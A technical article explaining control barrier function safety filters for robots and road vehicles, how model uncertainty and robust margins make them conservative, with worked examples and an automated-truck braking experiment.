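# Conservatism of control barrier function safety filters under model uncertainty

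## How the filter works and why an uncertain model makes it cautious

A control barrier function safety filter is a program that runs between a machine's controller and its motors. Many times a second, the controller proposes a command, such as a braking force or a set of joint speeds, and the filter checks it against a condition that keeps the machine inside a set of safe states. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest command that does. Engineers have built such filters for drones, robot arms, walking robots and road vehicles. Much of their appeal is that they work with any controller, including a neural network that nobody knows how to certify.

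The test relies on a model of how the machine responds to commands, and no model is exact, because tyres slip, loads change and motors lag. Designers therefore tighten the condition by a margin that covers the difference between model and machine. The margin protects the guarantee, but it also makes the machine stop earlier, drive slower or refuse a passage it could have got through. Control engineers call this loss of performance conservatism. The natural baseline for measuring it is an oracle filter, which uses the true dynamics and in practice exists only in simulation.

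The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics behind the filter to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a moving point can never leave a given set. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) dates the modern version to a 2014 paper and its later journal version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), which applied the method to simulated cruise control and lane keeping.

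### The safe set and the condition on commands

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, for instance its position and speed. The command $u$ is whatever the motors receive. Most of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics, in which the command enters linearly:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

The dot means "rate of change". The term $f$ is what the machine does with no command, and $g$ is how strongly each part of the command acts on each part of the state. For a pendulum that a motor holds upright, $f$ includes the effect of gravity, and $g$ describes how strongly the motor's torque acts on the pendulum.

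The safe set contains every state where a chosen function $h$ is zero or positive. Near a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall. In this literature, "safe" means that the set is forward invariant, meaning that no motion that starts inside it ever leaves.

Nagumo's result is that $h$ only has to stop falling at the boundary, where $h = 0$. As a rule for a controller this is awkward, because it does nothing until the last instant and then demands an abrupt change of command. An earlier remedy was to forbid $h$ from falling anywhere. That is safe too, but a robot 3 m from a wall could then never move to 2 m. The modern condition lies between the two. It lets $h$ fall, at a speed that shrinks as the boundary comes closer:

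$$\dot h(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $L_f h$ is how fast $h$ changes through the machine's own motion, and $L_g h$ is how sensitive $h$ is to the command. The number $\alpha$ is the decay rate, in units of 1/s. In general $\alpha$ can be any strictly increasing function that is zero at zero, but the linear version is common; for example, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it throughout. A function $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF) if at every state at least one allowed command satisfies the inequality.

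In the worst case, $h$ falls as fast as the inequality permits. Then $\dot h = -\alpha h$, so $h$ decays as $e^{-\alpha t}$ and never reaches zero. If noise has already pushed the machine outside the safe set, $h$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and $h$ has to rise. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues also gives a converse for closed and bounded safe sets. If any controller can keep the machine inside, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some choice of $\alpha$. So with a perfect model the form of the inequality is not restrictive, but the converse guarantees only that some $\alpha$ works, and a designer has to pick a particular one.

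Not every plausible $h$ qualifies. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, study an upright pendulum whose safe set is an ellipse of angles and angular velocities. A tilted ellipse qualifies, but an untilted one, which looks more natural, does not. When the pendulum is momentarily still at the untilted ellipse's largest angle, torque has no immediate effect on $h$, so the strict form of the condition has no solution. With the tilted ellipse and the paper's parameter values, $\alpha$ must be at most 2 per second for the condition to hold at every state, including those outside the ellipse.

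### The filter as a small optimization problem

Let $k(x)$ be the command that the nominal controller proposes. The filter solves

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_u \|u - k(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the unknown. Computers solve small quadratic programs very fast. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter on an electric motor drive that runs every 150 microseconds and takes at most about 28 microseconds to compute each update.

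With one constraint and no limits on the command, the solution fits on a line. Define the slack $\psi = L_f h + L_g h\,k + \alpha h$, the amount by which the proposed command clears the condition. Then

$$u^* = k + \frac{\max(0,\,-\psi)}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^\top$$

If the slack is positive, the filter leaves the proposed command unchanged. If it is negative, the filter pushes the command in the direction that raises $h$ most efficiently, only far enough to bring the slack back to zero. With command limits or several constraints, the formula has several cases. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions with a separate formula in each.

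With command limits, there may also be states where no allowed command satisfies the condition. The program is then infeasible, and the filter has no command to send to the motors unless the designer has provided a fallback.

### Adding the margin

Suppose the motors deliver $u + d$ when the filter sends $u$, where $d$ is an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds a bound $\delta$. The true rate of change of $h$ is then

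$$\dot h = L_f h + L_g h\,u + L_g h\,d$$

The filter can compute everything except the last term. That term is at its worst when $d$ has its full size and points in the direction that lowers $h$ fastest, and it then equals $-\|L_g h\|\,\delta$. Requiring the condition to hold even then gives the robust condition:

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u - \|L_g h(x)\|\,\delta \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The robust margin is the bound on the disturbance times the norm of $L_g h$, so it is large where $h$ reacts strongly to the command and zero where $h$ does not react. If the disturbance enters through a different channel from the command, as a side wind does, the margin uses the sensitivity of $h$ to that channel instead of $L_g h$. The effect of errors in $g$ grows with the command, which makes the optimization problem harder to solve.

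The margin makes the filter overly cautious for two reasons. It assumes a disturbance of full size in the worst direction at every moment, while the actual disturbance is usually smaller and often acts in a harmless direction. Also, $\delta$ is seldom measured. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, attribute the excessive caution of many worst-case designs to loose or uncertain bounds. A weaker guarantee, input-to-state safety, allows a disturbance to enlarge the set in which the state stays, by an amount that depends on the disturbance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) contains an early result of this type.

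*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) applies the same idea in discrete time. Its filter requires that the predicted next value of $h$, minus a margin $c$, be at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the present value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This conveniently reduces all uncertainty about the machine to one number, $c$. If the model's error in predicting $h$ is smaller than $c$, the true next value of $h$ is also at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the present value. Increasing $c$ only removes commands from the permitted set.

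### A wall and a gap

Take a robot that drives straight at a wall. Its state is the distance $h$ to the wall, and its command is the approach speed $v$. The true speed can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 m/s either way, so $\dot h = -(v + d)$ with $|d| \le 0.2$. The sensitivity $L_g h$ is $-1$, the margin is 0.2 m/s, and the robust condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha h - 0.2$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second and a constant nominal command of 1 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 1.2 m from the wall, then slows it. If the disturbance is zero, the robot comes to rest 0.2 m short of the wall, where the permitted speed reaches zero. If the robot always runs 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, its true speed is exactly $\alpha h$, and it creeps up to the wall without touching it. The robot uses the whole margin only in this worst case. If it always runs 0.2 m/s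 slower than commanded, it stalls 0.4 m from the wall, because the disturbance cancels the 0.2 m/s that the filter permits there.

With a margin, the filter can also push the robot away from the wall. If the robot starts 0.1 m from the wall with a nominal command of zero, the permitted speed is $-0.1$ m/s, so the filter backs it away. Without the margin, the filter would leave the command at zero. Krstic, whose first example is the same one-dimensional system without a disturbance, stresses that a CBF filter slows the approach to a boundary and does not repel the machine from it.

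Now suppose the robot is in a passage with 0.3 m of free width, and let $v$ be its sideways speed towards the left wall. The left wall requires $v \le \alpha h_1 - 0.2$, and the right wall requires $v \ge 0.2 - \alpha h_2$. Both can hold only if $\alpha(h_1 + h_2) \ge 0.4$. Since the two distances always add up to 0.3 m, $\alpha$ has to be at least 1.33 per second. For smaller $\alpha$, the program has no solution anywhere in the passage.

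A robot that can steer left or right faster than 0.2 m/s can always overcome the disturbance and get through the passage without hitting either wall. The filter blocks the passage because of the margin and the low decay rate together, and the designer can change either one. At $\alpha = 1$, the filter allows the passage if better measurements lower the disturbance bound from 0.2 to 0.15 m/s.

### What a higher decay rate costs

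Judging by the gap, a designer should raise $\alpha$, which recovers almost all of the lost space in the wall example. The table applies the formulas above to a robot with a nominal speed of 1 m/s and the same 0.2 m/s uncertainty.

| Decay rate (per second) | Distance at which slowing begins | Hardest slowing demanded | Resting distance with no disturbance | Narrowest passable gap | Longest safe time between updates |
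|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 2 s |
| 1 | 1.2 m | 1.2 m/s² | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 1 s |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 2.4 m/s² | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 0.12 m | 12 m/s² | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0.1 s |

The drawback, shown in the third column, is the braking required. While the filter is active, the commanded speed tracks $\alpha h$, so it must fall at $\alpha$ times the true speed. At $\alpha = 10$ per second, that deceleration exceeds the acceleration of gravity, and few wheeled robots can brake that hard. The example assumed that speed changes instantly on command.

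Suppose instead that the robot can slow at no more than 2 m/s². With a worst-case true speed of 1.2 m/s, $\alpha$ must not exceed 1.67 per second. The gap requires at least 1.33, so any value between 1.33 and 1.67 works. If the floor is wet and the robot can slow at only 1.5 m/s², the upper limit drops to 1.25, and no single decay rate works for both the wall and the gap unless the designer lowers the top speed to about 0.9 m/s.

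Sampling also limits how large $\alpha$ can be. The guarantee assumes that the filter solves its program continuously, but real filters solve it at intervals and hold the command in between. If the interval is $T$, a robot that starts at distance $h$ from the wall with the worst disturbance covers $\alpha h T$ before the next update, which leaves $(1 - \alpha T)h$. When $\alpha T$ exceeds 1, the robot can hit the wall within a single interval. The product $\alpha T$ plays the same role as the tuning parameter $s$ in the Bosch filter. Wabersich and colleagues describe $s = 1$ as only checking that the next state is still inside the set, and values near 0 as giving heavily damped, conservative behaviour. They do not treat low values as a mistake. Early, gentle intervention suits machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors, whose models also tend to be poor.

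*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, by Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, shows how sampled control can fail even at a modest decay rate. The paper simulates a system, modeled from flight data of a real quadrotor, under a filter with $\alpha = 1$ that updates every millisecond. The proposed command is a constant $-0.1$, but the filtered command eventually jumps between $-3.20$ and $2.04$, and the state leaves the safe set. This happens because $L_g h$ is zero along a line of states across the elliptical safe set. On that line the condition does not restrict the command, so the filter passes the unsafe proposal. Next to the line, $L_g h$ is tiny and the correction formula divides by its square, so the corrections become huge. One of the paper's repairs replaces the ellipse with a flat-sided set inside it,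 which stops the chattering but excludes some safe states.

A filter that is holding the machine at a limit also changes how the whole control loop behaves. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) finds that while a standard filter is active, the loop's phase margin (the extra lag it tolerates before becoming unstable) approaches 0 degrees and its gain margin (the change in gain it tolerates) approaches 0 dB. The constraint still holds in the model, but the loop is most sensitive to model error when the filter is needed, and the robust margin derived above accounts only for the disturbance's direct effect on $h$.

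### When the safe set itself has to shrink

A real robot controls its speed through its brakes. Let $D$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $u$ the commanded acceleration. Distance alone no longer works as $h$, because its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain $u$. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on safety filtering, states the general requirement that the command appear in the first derivative of $h$, a property called relative degree one.

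The 2019 survey has a recipe for such cases. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, follow it forward from the present state, and let $h$ be the smallest clearance along the way. For a robot that brakes at full strength $a$, the clearance left at standstill is

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 2 m/s with an assured deceleration of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.0 m. If a dusty floor or a heavier load lowers the assured deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 1.33 m.

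An error in the braking limit differs in kind from the 0.2 m/s error in the wall example. Consider a filter designed for braking at 2 m/s² on a robot that can manage only 1.5. It permits a speed of 2 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, from which the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. Adding a margin to the condition does not help, because with 0.5 m/s² of uncertainty the robust condition at that point requires braking at 2.5 m/s². The brakes cannot deliver that, so the program becomes infeasible. The designer has to exclude the state from the safe set by replacing 2 with 1.5 in the formula for $h$, which forbids every combination of speed and distance between the old boundary and the new one. At 1 m/s that strip is 8 cm wide. It grows with the square of the speed, to 33 cm at 2 m/s and 1.33 m at 4 m/s.

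Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish these two kinds of problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For a class of linear systems, they compute the smallest decay gain that makes a set of constraints compatible and identify the conflicts that no gain can remove. A suitable gain can resolve the conflict in the gap example, but no gain can resolve the braking robot's.

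Even with a perfect model, the set of states a designer wants to allow differs from the set a machine can stay within. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) gives a scalar example in which the state $x$ drifts as $x^3$, the command is limited to between $-0.5$ and $0.75$, and the designer wants to keep $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The command can cancel the drift only while $x$ is between roughly $-0.91$ and $0.79$, so no filter can make the rest of the interval safe. The paper's method starts from a small set that a simple backup controller can provably stay within, here about $-0.22$ to $0.22$, and enlarges it by predicting where that controller would lead from states further out. Longer predictions give a larger set and a less conservative filter, but according to the paper they are also more sensitive to model errors. Model uncertainty therefore also reduces the set of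 states the filter can allow.

### Measuring the loss and finding its cause

Conservatism shows up as lost states, lost commands or lost task performance, and the amounts need not move together.

Lost states are those that the oracle filter would allow and the robust one excludes. If the braking robot can actually always brake at 2 m/s², the states between 1.0 and 1.33 m at 2 m/s are lost. If the floor really is slippery, nothing is lost, because the oracle would exclude those states too. The wall robot keeps its whole safe set, but it cannot stay in the last 0.2 m. For a task that requires it to stay there, the effect is the same as losing those states.

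Lost commands are those the margin removes at a given state. For the wall robot with no disturbance, they are the top 0.2 m/s of the permitted approach speed at every state. Whether losing them changes the robot's behavior depends on the nominal controller. At 2 m from the wall, the filter permits 1.8 m/s and the oracle permits 2.0 m/s, so a robot that never exceeds 1 m/s is unaffected there.

Task performance is what the user sees, and the effect of the filter on it depends on the task. Suppose the robot starts 1 m from the wall with $\alpha = 1$, its controller always requests the highest speed it can get, and there is no actual disturbance. The robot comes within 0.3 m of the wall in 1.2 seconds under the oracle filter and in 2.1 seconds under the robust filter. If the task requires it to come within 0.15 m, it never gets there under the robust filter. A filter that loses little by one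 measure can thus fail completely by another, and a study that reports only the size of the safe set can miss this.

These results measure how much caution the margin adds. They capture little of the caution from other sources, because an oracle filter with the same $h$ and $\alpha$ shares it. If the decay rate is halved to 0.5 per second, the oracle takes 2.4 seconds to come within 0.3 m, longer than the robust filter takes at $\alpha = 1$. Thus a poorly tuned filter with a perfect model can be slower than a well-tuned one with a mediocre model.

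The choice of $h$ can make the filter even more conservative. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, simulate a wheeled robot that steers towards a goal past a round obstacle, with no model error. When $h$ is the distance to the obstacle, the robot drives up to it and stops, which they call "safe but overly conservative". Turning has no immediate effect on distance, so its entry in $L_g h$ is zero and the filter can only adjust speed. Adding a term to $h$ that penalizes heading towards the obstacle lets the filter use turning too, and the robot goes round. That simulation did not enforce the robot's speed limits, and the robot exceeded them. With the limits enforced and a backup controller that turns away at full rate, the robot got past the obstacle even without the extra term.

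Conservatism also depends on how the filter corrects a command. The standard program makes the smallest correction. Krstic shows that doubling this correction makes the filter optimal over an infinite horizon, for an objective that rewards both safety and closeness to the nominal command, and he describes the resulting filters as conservative relative to the standard one. With a perfect model, $\alpha = 1$ and a steady nominal command of 1 m/s, the doubled correction stops the wall robot 0.5 m from the wall, farther out than the 0.2 m left by the robust margin.

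In simulation, one can separate the causes of caution by giving the filter the true dynamics and setting the margin to zero. Any caution that disappears was due to model uncertainty. The rest comes from $\alpha$, $h$ or the correction rule, and a better model would not reduce it. This test is not possible on hardware, where the true dynamics are unknown. A robot that stops too early also looks the same whatever the cause.

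## The automated truck that followed too far behind

Nobody can run an oracle filter on a real machine, so the practical way to learn how much margin it needs is to try several and compare. Alan and colleagues, whose pendulum example appeared above, did this with a full-size truck in what they describe as the first experiment with a CBF filter on a road vehicle. The filter let the truck come too close to the vehicle ahead when it had no margin, and one of the margins they tried made the truck follow at twice the intended distance.

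### The braking test

The truck was an International ProStar+, a tractor in the heaviest US weight class, running without a trailer. A radio link supplied the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead. An onboard computer turned these into a commanded acceleration $u$, and a human steered. The filter's model is very simple. With $D$ the bumper-to-bumper distance, $v$ the truck's speed, and $v_L$ and $a_L$ the leader's speed and acceleration,

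$$\dot D = v_L - v, \qquad \dot v = u, \qquad \dot v_L = a_L$$

The model assumes the truck accelerates exactly as commanded at every instant. It also leaves out air drag and rolling resistance, which is safe because both slow the truck down.

The barrier function $h = D - \rho(v, v_L)$ is the number of metres by which the gap $D$ between the vehicles exceeds the minimum safe distance $\rho$, which is given by a quadratic formula. With the paper's parameters, $\rho$ is 2 m at standstill and 21.5 m when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s. The decay rate is low, at 0.1 per second. The nominal cruise controller settles 25 m behind a leader moving at 16 m/s, which leaves $h$ at about 3.5 m.

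Because a human driver never brakes the same way twice, Alan and colleagues recorded the lead vehicle during one hard braking manoeuvre and streamed the recording to the truck in every run. A real vehicle drove ahead and imitated the recorded motion for onlookers, but the researchers computed $h$ from the recording.

In simulation, the truck stopped without crashing whether or not it used the filter. The nominal controller alone let the distance drop below the required minimum, while the filter braked harder and kept $h$ above zero. On the road, $h$ consistently fell below zero in both cases over repeated runs. One run with the nominal controller ended in a collision.

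The logs showed that this happened because the truck's actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded one. The engine and brakes take time to respond, and the model ignores this delay. Even a short lag produces a large error during an emergency stop. Suppose the command falls steadily by 8 m/s² over one second and the truck responds half a second late. After half a second, the truck is braking 4 m/s² less than commanded, and the error stays that large for another half second before it starts to shrink.

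Alan and colleagues treated the whole difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance $d$, so that $\dot v = u + d$, rather than modeling the engine and brakes in more detail. The largest disturbance in the logs was about 4 m/s², which they rounded up to a bound $\delta$ of 4.5 m/s². Feeding the recorded disturbance back into the simulation reproduced both failures.

That bound comes from runs with the original filter. The error arises from lag, so it depends on how abruptly the controller changes its commands, and adding a margin to the filter may make the error larger or smaller. The error also peaked in the middle of an emergency stop, but a fixed bound applies during steady cruising too.

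### Input-to-state safety

The robust condition from the previous section could handle this disturbance, but the truck would have to follow much farther behind. At 16 m/s, each 1 m/s² of braking raises the rate of change of $h$ by 1.58 m/s, so the worst-case margin is 1.58 × 4.5, or 7.1 m/s. When the truck follows steadily, $h$ is constant, so the condition holds only if $\alpha h$ is at least the margin. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, $h$ would have to be at least 71 m, which puts the truck 93 m behind the leader, or almost six seconds at that speed.

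A filter with no margin still has some robustness, because the condition makes $h$ rise whenever it is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows that the safe set stays invariant if the disturbance fades to nothing as the state approaches the set. If the disturbance persists but is small enough, the state converges to a somewhat larger set, whose size grows with the disturbance. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends this to barrier functions for machines whose command does not appear in the first derivative of $h$.

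For the truck, this inherent robustness is too weak to be useful. At speeds up to 20 m/s, the magnitude of $L_g h$ is at most 2.3, so a disturbance of 4.5 m/s² can lower the rate of change of $h$ by at most 10.4 m/s. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the plain filter therefore guarantees only that $h$ stays above about −104 m. The minimum safe distance at these speeds is at most 36 m, so this guarantee does not rule out a collision.

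Input-to-state safety (ISSf) gives the designer something in between. The idea goes back to a 2016 paper by Romdlony and Jayawardhana, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) turned it into a recipe for controllers: take a controller that is safe without disturbances and add $L_g h^\top$ to its command, which pushes in the direction that raises $h$ fastest. Later versions scale this push by a constant $1/\epsilon$. As a condition on the command, it reads

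$$L_f h + L_g h\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \frac{\|L_g h\|^2}{\epsilon}$$

To see what this guarantees, write $G$ for $\|L_g h\|$ and let the disturbance push in the worst direction at full strength. Then

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \frac{G^2}{\epsilon} - G\delta$$

The new term grows with the square of $G$, while the harm from the disturbance grows only in proportion to $G$. Completing the square shows how much harm can be left over:

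$$\frac{G^2}{\epsilon} - G\delta = \left(\frac{G}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} - \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\delta}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{\epsilon\delta^2}{4} \;\ge\; -\frac{\epsilon\delta^2}{4}$$

So $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \epsilon\delta^2/4$. Once $h$ has fallen to

$$h^* = -\frac{\epsilon\,\delta^2}{4\alpha}$$

the right-hand side is zero and $h$ cannot fall further. The state stays in an enlarged set, $h \ge h^*$, which shrinks back to the original safe set as the disturbance or $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The bound $\delta$ appears only in the guarantee. The filter runs without it, and a designer who has guessed $\delta$ wrong still gets a guarantee, only with a different $h^*$.

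For the truck with $\epsilon = 0.8$, the filter guarantees only that $h$ stays above $-\frac{0.8 \times 4.5^2}{4 \times 0.1} = -40.5$ m, which again permits a collision at any speed.

A smaller $\epsilon$ would give a better floor, but it also pushes the truck further back. At 16 m/s the extra term is $1.58^2/0.8$, or 3.1 m/s, equivalent to 2 m/s² of additional braking. The truck can hold a steady distance only where $\alpha h$ equals this term, which puts $h$ at 31 m and the truck 53 m behind the leader. On the road, Alan and colleagues measured a distance of about 50 m, which was 25.43 m longer than the desired 25 m. The margin's size and the low decay rate therefore account for most of the excess distance.

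### A margin that fades with distance

A truck with 30 m to spare does not need the same margin as one with half a metre. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the constant $\epsilon$ with a function that grows with $h$:

$$\epsilon(h) = \epsilon_0\, e^{\lambda h}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the constant version. With a positive $\lambda$, the margin shrinks exponentially as the truck moves further inside the safe set. The main setting in the road experiment was $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. With both vehicles at 16 m/s, this margin adds 3.2 m/s² of braking at the boundary of the safe set, 0.4 m/s² at $h = 5$ m and less than 0.1 m/s² at $h = 10$ m. The constant $\epsilon$ of 0.8 adds 2 m/s² everywhere.

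The proof is almost the same as before, provided $\epsilon$ never decreases as $h$ grows. The floor now appears on both sides of its own equation:

$$h^* = -\frac{\epsilon_0\, e^{\lambda h^*}\delta^2}{4\alpha}$$

For this setting, the equation is $h^* = -25.3\,e^{0.4 h^*}$. Its solution is $h^* = -4.38$ m, where the exponential is 0.173. The floor has risen from −40.5 m to −4.38 m, even though the new margin is smaller than the old one at every $h$ above about 1.2 m. The exponential also applies outside the safe set, so when $h$ is negative, $\epsilon$ becomes very small and the margin very large, which keeps $h$ from falling as far.

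The 2021 paper tested the idea only in simulation, using a detailed commercial truck simulator that models the clutch, gearbox, tyres and brakes. The lead vehicle braked from 15 m/s to a stop, with deceleration reaching 8 m/s². A cruise controller that satisfied the CBF condition in the simple model let $h$ go negative, and so did one with a constant $\epsilon$ of 2.5. A constant $\epsilon$ of 1.5 kept $h$ positive, but the truck then left such a large gap, even at constant speed, that other drivers would probably have cut in. The fading margin kept $h$ positive without the large gap. The paper's proposed next step was a test on a real truck, and the road experiment followed.

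### Nine settings on the road

Alan and colleagues tested nine pairs of $\epsilon_0$ and $\lambda$ on the truck, three times each. The table sorts the pairs by extra following distance, which is how far beyond the desired 25 m the truck followed before the leader braked.

| Extra following distance (m) | $\epsilon_0$ (s³/m) | $\lambda$ (1/m) | Lowest $h$ on the road (m) | Requirement met | Guaranteed floor for $h$ (m) |
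|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.43 | 0.8 | 0 | 22.09 | yes | −40.5 |
| 6.19 | 3 | 0 | 2.99 | yes | −151.9 |
| 4.70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | yes | −4.38 |
| 4.69 | 4 | 0 | 1.02 | yes | −202.5 |
| 4.34 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | yes | −7.01 |
| 3.54 | 5 | 0 | −0.45 | no | −253.1 |
| 3.07 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.86 | no | −7.59 |
| 2.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.27 | no | −3.80 |
| 2.22 | 0.8 | 0.35 | −1.03 | no | −5.64 |

With the constant $\epsilon$ of 0.8, the truck followed 3.2 seconds behind the leader, compared with 1.6 seconds for the nominal controller, and never used 22 m of the room it kept. With the pair 0.5 and 0.4, it followed 29.7 m behind the leader, or 1.9 seconds. The lowest value of $h$ was then 0.35 m, so the truck used nearly all of its room and still met the original requirement that $h$ stay above zero.

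Four pairs broke the requirement, by 0.45 to 1.27 m. The guaranteed floor does not predict which ones. The pair with the strongest guarantee, −3.80 m, had the worst violation, while the constant $\epsilon$ of 4, with a floor of −202.5 m, passed. Every pair that left at least 4.34 m of extra following distance passed, and every pair that left 3.54 m or less failed.

Brake lag explains this. When the leader brakes, the truck continues at nearly full speed until its own brakes take hold, so it needs spare distance to cover that delay. A margin that fades quickly as $h$ grows lets the truck start closer. The margin returns strongly as $h$ shrinks, but it acts through the same slow brakes. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.5 with $\epsilon_0$ at 0.5 improved the theoretical floor by more than half a metre but turned a pass into a failure.

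The fading margin's benefit on the road is less clear. The truck behaved almost identically with the pair 0.8 and 0.25 as with the constant $\epsilon$ of 4, and the following distances differed by 0.35 m, but the guaranteed floors were −7.01 m and −202.5 m respectively. So the fading margin mostly improved what Alan and colleagues could prove about the truck. To guarantee −7.01 m with a constant $\epsilon$, they would have needed a value of about 0.14, and by the steady-following calculation above, the truck would then have stayed about 200 m behind the leader.

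If a few metres of spare distance decide whether the truck passes, simply adding those metres to the minimum safe distance and using the plain filter might have worked as well. The 2021 paper mentions a principled version of this, shrinking the safe set so that its enlarged version fits inside the original. The road experiment did not include a plain filter with a longer minimum distance, so it cannot show whether the fading margin works better.

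All nine pairs also used the same decay rate, $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, which matters as much as $\epsilon$. With a constant $\epsilon$, the steady following distance depends on the product $\alpha\epsilon$, while the floor depends on the ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$. By the formulas, raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 and setting $\epsilon = 0.8$ would give the same following distance as $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\epsilon = 4$, but a floor of −8.1 m instead of −202.5 m. As with the wall robot, the higher $\alpha$ would make commands sharper. On a truck with slow brakes, sharper commands cause larger errors, so the 4.5 m/s² bound might no longer hold.

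### What was proved and what was observed

Even the pair that passed with a floor of −4.38 m is not proven to prevent a collision. At standstill the minimum safe distance is 2 m, so $h$ can be −4.38 m only if the vehicles overlap. If the bound on the disturbance holds, the guarantee rules out a collision with a stopped leader only when the truck is moving faster than about 2 m/s. In the tests $h$ never fell below 0.35 m, but there were only three runs, all with one truck behind one recorded leader.

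The truck did better than its guarantee because it met a nearly full-strength disturbance only briefly. At 16 m/s and $h = 0$, the margin with $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ adds 3.2 m/s² of braking, which is less than the 4.5 m/s² the brakes might fall short by. The truck stayed safe either because the large error had passed by the time $h$ was close to zero, or because the error was never quite that large in those runs.

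ISSf as such only describes how far the safe set grows, so it cannot express that a filter is too cautious. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, fill this gap. They start from the observation that nearly all robust CBF methods add some term $\sigma$ to the right-hand side of the condition, and they list eleven published choices of $\sigma$, including the worst-case margin and the ISSf term. Then they define $H = h - h^*$ and ask for which $h^*$ the set $H \ge 0$ is invariant. The answer is any $h^*$ for which, at every state where $h = h^*$,

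$$(\text{unknown effect on } \dot h) + \sigma \;\ge\; \alpha h^*$$

A negative $h^*$ measures how much safety the machine loses because of the uncertainty. When $h^*$ is positive, the machine can never reach the outer part of its safe set, and $h^*$ measures this conservatism.

The wall robot from the previous section has a true speed error of at most 0.2 m/s, and its $\alpha$ is 1 per second. If the designer assumes an error of up to 0.4 m/s, $h^*$ is 0.2 m, and the robot stays at least 0.2 m from the wall even under the worst real disturbance. If the designer assumes 0.1 m/s, $h^*$ is −0.1 m and the robot may hit the wall. The paper shows the same pattern on a pendulum pushed sideways by an unknown force of up to 2 N. The pendulum leaves its safe set if the designer assumes half the true bound, and stays in a smaller region inside that set if the designer assumes twice the bound. The calculation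 needs the true bound, which the designer does not have, so it is more useful for judging a filter after careful measurement than for tuning one beforehand.

The paper reports better guarantees for ISSf filters than the original theory gives, and the truck example shows one way to improve a guarantee. Completing the square assumes the least favourable value of $G$, which is about 0.2 for the pair 0.5 and 0.4. But the truck's $G$ is never below 0.5 at the speeds in question, and using its actual range in the condition above raises the floor from −4.38 m to about −3.4 m.

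The condition only has to hold where $h = h^*$, so a margin can shrink inside the safe set without weakening the guarantee. One of the eleven listed methods applies the full worst-case margin at the boundary, reduces it farther inside the set, and still guarantees $h \ge 0$. On the truck, it would require 4.5 m/s² more braking at the boundary than the leader's manoeuvre already requires.

### When the brakes cannot deliver the margin

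That last requirement may exceed the truck's braking limit, which the 2021 simulations set at 6 m/s². Suppose both vehicles travel at 16 m/s with $h = 0$, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The plain condition already requires the truck to brake at 4.3 m/s². The margin with $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ adds 3.2, for a total of 7.4 m/s², so no allowed command satisfies the condition. The 2021 simulations used $\epsilon_0 = e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, which corresponds to 230 m/s² of extra braking at the boundary at 15 m/s. The simulated truck did well because the margin kept it away from the boundary.

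Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the smallest $\epsilon$ that a machine's actuators can support. At a given state, take the allowed command that raises $h$ most and compute the slack $s$ by which it clears the plain CBF condition. The condition with the margin has a solution exactly when

$$\epsilon(h) \;\ge\; \frac{\|L_g h\|^2}{s}$$

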